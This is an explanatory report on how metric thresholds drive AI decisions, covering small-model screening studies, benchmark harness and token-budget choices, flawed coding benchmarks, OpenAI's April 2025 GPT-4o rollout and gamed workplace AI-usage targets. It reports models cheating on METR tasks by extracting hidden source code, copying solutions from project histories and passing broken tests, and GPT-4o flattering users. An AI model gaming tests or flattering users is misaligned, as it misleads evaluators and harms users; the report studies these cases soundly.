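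Magnusson and colleagues also tried measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, rather than counting correct answers. This probability can rise before the model starts getting questions right. Using it lifted decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks from near chance to about 80%, but did not improve it on two mathematics benchmarks. The advantage also faded as the small models approached the size of the target. Plain accuracy then became the better guide, and the probability measure sometimes got worse with more compute. When runs are promoted in stages, later promotions may therefore need a different metric from the first.

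### Early leaders that lose later

Short tests can also systematically favour one type of model. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) reports 613 training runs of small language models, most lasting between 2 and 10 minutes. The study varied five settings in planned combinations to estimate the effect of each. The metric was bits per byte, which measures how compactly a model encodes text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

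The larger batch size made the score worse by 0.185 bits per byte after 2 minutes, 0.082 after 5 and 0.035 after 10. A deeper model made it worse by 0.111, 0.057 and 0.018 at the same times. Large models process less text per minute, so a short time limit puts them at a disadvantage that shrinks as training continues. The best combination after 10 minutes was third of four after an hour, when a deeper model led. On a second machine with a different chip and operating system, the 10-minute leader from the first machine came last of the four at both 10 and 60 minutes. The deeper model had the best average on both machines in runs of up to 24 hours.

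Random tries could also find a good recipe. In three of five batches of 16, the best result equalled or beat the best from the original 10-minute screen. The planned combinations added an estimate of how much each setting mattered and how quickly that changed.

In a follow-up, *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026), Chavarro Polania tested a promotion schedule on 12 candidates, using the same two machines. After a 2-minute equipment check, the stages lasted 5 minutes, 10 minutes, an hour and 12 hours. The table tracks the ranks of the eventual winner and the 10-minute leader, based on their average scores.

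| Stage | Candidates | Eventual winner | 10-minute leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 9th | 1st |
| 10 minutes, repeated | 9 | 4th | 1st |
| 1 hour | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| 12 hours | 3 | 1st | 3rd |

At 5 minutes, different candidates led on the two machines. One machine's leader was fourth on the other, whose own leader was fifth on the first. The eventual winner was tenth on one machine and eighth on the other, so a rule that kept the best third would have dropped it on both. A rule that kept the best three of nine at the 10-minute stage would also have dropped it, by about 0.00005 bits per byte.

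It survived because the schedule reserved a place for the best candidate from the earlier study. This can protect a slow starter that someone already has reason to believe in, but it doesn't help find an unknown one.

The schedule also had a stopping rule. Before the last 12-hour runs, Chavarro Polania wrote down how close the two rivals had to come to the leader for him to continue to 24-hour runs. The runner-up had to be within 0.010 bits per byte of the leader in every run. Its gap averaged 0.019 and reached 0.023, so it failed, and he didn't do the 24-hour runs. The runner-up would have passed if the rule had instead allowed an average gap of 0.020.

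The 12-hour runs of the three finalists used 144 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Continuing all four candidates from the one-hour stage would have taken 192, and continuing all nine from the 10-minute stage would have taken 432. Chavarro Polania cautions that these larger figures are only calculations. Nobody ran the skipped candidates for 12 hours, so nobody knows whether one of them would have won. The winner was also the largest finalist, and each stage used new seeds, so the results can't separate the effects of longer training, size and luck. He didn't compare the schedule with Hyperband or ASHA.

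### Which early metric should decide

Most automatic searches use validation loss, the error on data kept out of training, to choose which candidates get more compute. *A Systematic Study on Early Stopping Metrics in HPO* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with training loss, the error on the data the model learns from. The study used nine tasks and repeated each search 1,000 times with different random selections of candidates.

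On a set of image-recognition tasks, choosing by training loss produced final models that were 0.72 percentage points more accurate on average than choosing by validation loss. The improvement of "up to 24.76%" in the paper's abstract is the largest difference in the experiments and a poor guide to a typical search. On some other tasks, the result reversed when candidates had larger budgets. For one set of tabular data, validation loss was then better by about 0.2 to 0.3 points.

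Guan and colleagues attribute the early advantage of training loss to its steadiness. Validation loss fluctuates at the start of training, especially for the models with the greatest capacity. A rule that acts while a model's validation loss is temporarily high can therefore drop the candidate with the most room to improve. Later the fluctuations subside, and validation loss better indicates how a model will do on new data. A rule that used training loss early and validation loss only near the end of learning generally did at least as well as using either alone.

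Their analysis also shows that more test data makes a wrong choice less likely only if the better candidate is already ahead when the decision is made. If it is still behind, more data makes the wrong choice more certain, because the test measures the current order more precisely. Testing on more text at 5 minutes would therefore probably not have saved Chavarro Polania's winner.

Random seeds add an error that a longer test can't remove either. Among the largest *DataDecide* models, runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some recipes. If two recipes have a true gap of d, and single runs have a standard deviation of s, the chance of picking the worse recipe after K runs of each is

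P(wrong) = Φ(−d√K / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a simplified form of a formula from Guan and colleagues, and it assumes independent, normally distributed errors. With a gap of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of a wrong choice is 24% with one run of each recipe and 11% with three. In Guan and colleagues' own experiments, averaging over three seeds improved the final result in nearly every setting, but it also triples the cost of the early runs.

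In one set of 90 runs in Chavarro Polania's factorial study, seeds accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in scores. Their share was so small because he had deliberately included some of the best and worst candidates and three different time limits, which produced much larger differences. Seeds can still matter to a promotion rule, because it makes most of its mistakes between candidates with similar scores, where a small difference between seeds can decide the order.

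Seeds also complicate the laboratory's 80% rule. Suppose a recipe produces models whose true ability averages 78%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About one model in six will have a true ability of 80% or more. Promoting such a model isn't a false trigger, because its true ability meets the threshold. But if the laboratory then trains a larger model from scratch with the same recipe, the new run will use a new seed, and the laboratory has no reason to expect that seed to be as lucky.

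### What a mistake costs

Promotion on early scores saved much of the compute in these experiments and usually kept a good candidate. Researchers can measure its error rate only if someone also trains the rejected candidates, which took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for *DataDecide*. A laboratory that skips this step can't know its own error rate, and it can't assume that the 20% from *DataDecide* applies. The largest models in that study had 1 billion parameters, and all of its models used the same ratio of training data to model size. The finalists in the staged-promotion study had 50 million parameters or fewer. Nobody has shown that the same error rates hold when a developer promotes from a 1-billion-parameter model to one a hundred times larger.

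Every search also had a single objective, and the researchers counted a promotion as correct if the candidate later did well on that objective. They didn't ask whether the final score reflected anything users would value, or whether the chosen model was safe.

Mistakes in these experiments also did little harm. In the search with 81 candidates, the worst outcome is that the final model is mediocre and the researcher has wasted 405 units of compute they had already agreed to use. Anyone who doubts the result can run the search again. A company that wrongly expands a deployment can withdraw the product, but it can't undo any harm the product did to users in the meantime.

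## Audits showing that the test set-up can decide whether a threshold is crossed

A model can also reach or miss a threshold because of a choice its testers made. They decide how long it may work, what it may remember between steps, which answers count as correct and what happens if it cheats. Auditors can measure the effect of a choice by changing it and retesting the same model. In several recent cases, one choice would have determined whether a trigger fired.

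### How to score cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon depended mainly on how it scored such attempts.

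| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a company will expand a deployment once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours. METR's standard method would not trigger the expansion, but either alternative would. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and two of them are far above its 16-hour limit for reliable results.

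All three treatments have drawbacks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding a leaked answer, which a real job would rarely contain. A releasing trigger would then also reward cheating with more resources, which is a case of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

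The figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR catches. According to its page on time horizons, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheating they miss counts as a success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same tasks and scoring rule might still get different results.

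METR concluded from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A trigger tied to the time horizon alone would not have taken that evidence into account. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

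### How to fit the curve

Even without cheating, a time horizon depends on how the analyst fits the curve. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its method that had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would take a model from 14 hours to just over 11, so a company with a 12-hour trigger could have spent the money before METR found the mistake.

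Later that month, METR (2026) published a note on how other reasonable choices would affect the results. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which the model did unusually well. An evaluator might exclude public tasks in case the model had trained on them. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. Either choice is defensible, but the model would cross a 10-hour threshold only if the public tasks were included.

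The note also describes a case in which better performance lowers the estimated time horizon. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced its estimate from 12 hours to 9. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. A developer that fixed its model's careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore push the model below a 10-hour threshold.

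The human times are uncertain too. The current set has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR regards the selection of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, and the results of most of the alternative analyses fell within its published confidence intervals.

### What the model can remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A model has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Only the second score would have crossed an 80% threshold.

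The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can build on its earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings in the test set-up. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model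 scored higher and produced about a sixth as many output tokens (word fragments).

Different reasoning settings explain little of the gap between Astra's two headline scores. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% with the adapter, while no setting on the Standard harness reached 63%. At the maximum setting, the test cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness, or about 5.7 and 2.4 points per $1,000. Astra would therefore have met a target of 4 points per $1,000 with the adapter and missed it with the Standard harness, the same result as with the 80% threshold.

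ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows fair comparisons because it is a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. It now reports both results. OpenAI prefers the settings it uses in its own products, though it also benefits from higher scores. The better choice depends on what the trigger releases. A company that will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features learns more from the adapter score, while a company choosing between providers needs the same harness for each.

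Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests nearly a thirteenfold improvement, but the improvement on the Standard harness alone was about eightfold. An investor who had promised money for a tenfold improvement would have paid because the two scores came from different harnesses.

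### How much the evaluator spends

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that this limit can strongly affect the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The models would therefore cross a threshold of 8 hours only if the evaluator used the higher limit.

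The token limit matters so much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model can fail them because it runs out of tokens. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

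The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A company that forecasts when a trigger will be met needs to know which budget the forecast assumes.

Extra inference compute does not raise every score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with compute budgets well above the usual ones. They also used earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks. The table gives the average gains on the five main benchmarks. Where published budgets vary, gains are measured from the top of the usual range.

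| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

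The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, AISI reports an increase of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely rose even though the usual budget is tiny.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't provide that feedback. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks.

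These choices give an organisation considerable control over a trigger that depends on its own tests. A team that wants more resources can allow longer runs or more attempts, while a company that wants to stay below a safety threshold can keep its test budget small. Either could report its results truthfully and still get the decision it wanted, unless the rule specifies the budget and the number of attempts.

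### When to stop testing

Larger token budgets make each trial more expensive, so evaluators have a reason to run fewer trials. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that ends parts of a test early when more data would add little. As results come in, it calculates a credible interval (97% by default), which is a range likely to contain the model's true performance. The tool stops repeating a question, or testing a whole group of questions, when the interval is narrower than a width chosen in advance. It can also stop when more data barely narrows the interval.

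If a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so testing continues for longer. This extra caution is used because a single rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tried optstop in nine settings that combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each test repeated about 200 questions ten times, for roughly 2,000 trials. The software ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have ended the test. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials, or 81% on average. It would have changed scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.2 points at most.

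These savings come from one test design and would be smaller for a test with fewer questions or repetitions. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to activate the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately. In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

The main advantage of optstop for a metric trigger is that it stops testing once the estimate is precise, whichever side of the threshold the estimate is on, so checking the results repeatedly doesn't favour lucky scores. But a precise estimate may not show whether the model has reached the threshold. With a target width of 5 points and a threshold of 80%, a test could end with an interval from 78.5% to 83.5%. Pilditch also describes stopping rules that continue testing until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses, which would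 suit a trigger better because the question is whether the model is above or below the threshold.

Cutting 81% of the trials would also allow about five times as many tokens for each remaining trial at the same total cost. That would help, but it is much smaller than the twentyfold increase in AISI's cybersecurity tests, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

### Faulty questions

A benchmark may also contain questions that no model can fairly pass, or that a model can pass without doing the work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a 500-problem benchmark that the company had helped create. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not consistently solved, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions,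 for example because a solution didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned.

The audit covered only problems that the model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, and the 362 that weren't audited may contain more faults. If nobody could solve the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model would have to solve about 96% of the remaining problems to reach an 80% threshold.

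OpenAI also found that every model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. The best score at the time was 80.9%, high enough to set off an 80% trigger. But faulty tests had lowered that score and leaked answers had probably raised it, by unknown amounts.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Automated investigators, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, confirmed 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

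The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of faults, and 482 by the engineers' higher count. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher one. Some tasks were broken because their tests accepted incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

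The research group Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The benchmark's hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Each correct answer in that tier now adds 2.3 percentage points, so fixing a single faulty problem could take a model across a threshold.

### Who rates the work, and in what units

Some metrics have no answer key, so someone has to judge the results. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. Suppose a trigger releases more research compute at 25%. If the models had wrongly credited Claude with one-twentieth of the work they said it led, the true share would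 be 24.7%, and the compute would have been released below the threshold. Human raters could check for such errors by grading a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

The unit of measurement can matter as much as the choice of rater. A July 2026 note from METR compared measures of ability based on human time with measures based on money. Suppose an expert needs ten hours for a task and charges $100 an hour, or $1,000 in total. A model that completes the task for $50 and one that completes it for $3,000 get equal credit in a time horizon, as long as both stay within the test's limits. Measured in money, only the $50 model is better value than the expert.

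One measure based on money is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a human given the same amount. A price cut alone could change this measure and set off a trigger. If the provider of the model that cost $3,000 cut its prices by 75%, the task would cost $750 and the model would beat the expert. The measure is also unstable where human and model scores rise with spending at similar rates, and it has no finite value once models outperform humans at every budget. METR suggests that the ratio of human cost to model cost for a fixed score would still be useful then.

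Any such ratio depends on how the evaluator prices human work. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a brain for that time would cost about 0.067 cents. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so the choice between them could decide whether almost any trigger based on relative cost is met.

The table applies hypothetical thresholds to some of the results above. Each threshold lies between the two results, so the decisions differ. A threshold of 10 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would instead have produced the same decision under all three treatments of cheating.

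| Metric | Hypothetical threshold | Convention A | Convention B | Decision under A | Decision under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% time horizon | 40 hours | Cheating counts as failure: 11.3 hours | Cheating attempts discarded: 71 hours | No expansion | Expand |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% time horizon | 10 hours | Private tasks only: 7 h 11 min | All tasks: 11 h 59 min | No expansion | Expand |
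| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 score | 80% | Standard harness: 62.7% | Provider Adapter: 99.9% | No expansion | Expand |
| Best models, 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks | 8 hours | 2.5 million tokens: about 2 hours | 50 million tokens: about 14 hours | No expansion | Expand |
| Share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 30% | Automated review with a researcher: 27.4% | Human engineers: 34.1% | Keep the benchmark | Retire it |

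## Cases of product launches and workplace targets driven by a metric

Organisations have also relied heavily on metrics when launching products and setting workplace targets, although people still made the decision in most documented cases.

### How a staged rollout works

Companies that run large online services often release a new version through a staged rollout. The company gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users, say 1%, while the rest keep the old one. It then runs an A/B test, which compares live metrics for the two groups, such as error rates, user ratings and how often people return. If the new version's metrics hold up for a set period, the company expands the share to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. If a metric falls below a minimum, the company returns all users to the old version.

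Software can take each of these steps without a person involved. When it does, each widening is a releasing trigger, and the return to the old version is a restricting trigger.

Random error matters less here than in a benchmark because so many people take part. Suppose 10,000 users in each group rate an answer and about 70% approve. The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points, so a real improvement of 2 points will be easy to see. But extra ratings only make the company surer that people like the answers, not that the answers are true. A two-day stage also can't detect harm that takes a month to appear.

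### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first account of the episode, reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

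The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores a model is trained to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

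OpenAI ran several kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported about this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Open-ended conversations with the model | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
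| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the people testing an update to the model didn't name it as the problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' subjective doubts against the update's good results. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

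People therefore made the launch decision themselves, and they gave the numbers more weight than the warning they knew about. An automatic rule based on the offline and A/B results would probably have launched the update too. A rule could have stopped it only by letting the testers' doubts block a launch.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used as part of the model's training. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in the test whether or not its answers had improved. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of causal failure, in which training on a metric weakens its link with the goal.

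OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday, two days after the rollout was complete, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Holding the update at 10% of users over the weekend would have exposed far fewer people, although the smaller group might also have produced weaker warning signs.

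The first account promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight, which would change the metric. The second also changed the launch rules. Problems such as hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. This is closer to an all-must-pass rule, because users' approval can no longer offset a failure in behaviour. OpenAI also said it would:

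- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process
- sometimes run an early "alpha" test with volunteers
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI didn't say who could veto a launch, or how serious testers' doubts would have to be to block one. It published no scores from the offline or A/B tests, so outsiders can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was. They also don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so they can't estimate how many good launches a veto might block.

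### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within 12 months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the main version of the code per engineer per month.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this "2×" mandate using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools before or after it reached the target, so reaching the target didn't release any money. But the study shows how a target ratio can mislead a company that does use one to release resources.

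Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These figures cover the 564 developers with at least three active months. The company's own metric, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31. By either measure, the company met its target in the tenth month.

AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods found average effects of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. A trigger set at 2 would have acted on the full increase, including any part caused by other changes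 since early 2025.

The evidence suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase followed each developer's own adoption of AI, while output rose by only about 10% at the date of the mandate. None of these checks measures what the added code accomplished.

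Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to only about 1.7 times their July level. The average cost in April was roughly $19 per pull request. But the extra $814 a month per developer bought only about 18 more pull requests than in July, at roughly $45 each, so the average made the added spending look more productive than it was. Some of the extra money may have replaced spending on Cursor, a tool the company dropped in February 2026.

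The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times, so reviewers couldn't keep up. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
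| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Both measures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. A merge is also weaker evidence of quality when reviewers approve more code without comment. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically, which made its target easier to reach.

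Nobody knows what the company would have achieved with the same tools and no target, because the 113 developers in the study who never adopted AI worked under the same mandate, and there was no second company for comparison. The company had many new code repositories and unlimited AI budgets, so He and colleagues consider the results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The estimated gain from adopting AI was 44% in newer repositories but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. A company that tested AI only on new code could therefore meet a target that it would miss across all its code.

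### Why more code need not mean more software

A pull request is an intermediate product, and customers benefit only when the company releases software they use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed output from the first line of code to the finished release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

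The table gives the estimated effects of adopting three kinds of tool together: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes. The last column applies a hypothetical rule that doubles a company's AI budget when output per developer reaches twice the baseline.

| What the company counts | Output relative to baseline | Does the budget double? |
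|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | Yes |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | Yes |
| Commits | 2.8 times | Yes |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Yes |
| Projects | 1.5 times | No |
| Releases | 1.3 times | No |

The developers and their tools are the same in every row, so whether spending rises depends only on the choice of stage. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do at later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a single stage depends equally on the two. If A is the AI's output, H is human effort and both start at 1, the stage's output is

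Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code could raise it by no more than 26%. Once code is abundant, doubling human effort nearly doubles output. A trigger based on the amount of code would keep directing money to AI tools, although spending it on reviewers would raise output far more.

An early-stage metric is still tempting because it responds quickly. A team may make hundreds of commits in a month and only one release, so commits give a steadier figure and are easier to credit to one person. Extra code also tends to create work for other people. If a company compares pull requests with its spending on AI tools, the ratio leaves out the reviewers' added hours.

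The gap between code and releases might close with time, in which case a trigger based on commits would have acted too early rather than wrongly. A single release can also contain more features than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. But Demirer and colleagues found that although four large app marketplaces received more new apps, total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which. The study also excludes most software that companies build for internal use.

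### Targets and rankings for using AI

Some companies have measured how much AI their staff use instead of what the staff produce with it. These companies often count tokens. AI providers also charge by the token, so an employee who uses more tokens to meet a target spends the company's money before anyone checks whether the work was useful.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. In May, the Financial Times article *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* quoted employees who said colleagues were giving AI agents pointless work to raise their totals. Amazon had told staff it wouldn't use the token figures in performance evaluations, but several believed their managers were watching the figures anyway.

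Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to raise their rank, one of them after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. A spokesperson quoted by Mediaweek said that a group of employees had created it and that it was "not a formal or approved tool". The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff it had been built with good intentions but had created extra costs. If the spokesperson is right, even an unofficial ranking changed how people worked.

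These reports show that some employees inflated their use, but not how many did or how many tokens they wasted. Most of the employees spoke anonymously. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a leaderboard that fails than one that works. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes Shopify's 2025 leaderboard as a success.

A leaderboard can push spending further than a fixed target. A developer can meet a weekly-use target with one short request, but a ranking has no such limit because each person's position depends on what everyone else does. The Pragmatic Engineer also describes a workplace that flags anyone who uses less than $170 of tokens a month. Many developers there look up their colleagues' spending and aim slightly above the average. If everyone spent 10% more than the previous month's average, spending would more than triple in a year,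 even if the minimum stayed the same.

Other companies have also rewarded heavy AI use. Managers at Meta and Shopify have taken employees' AI use into account in performance reviews, according to the Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing*. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* reports that a Meta employee created a leaderboard that gave heavy users titles such as "Cache Wizard". The leaderboard is no longer running.

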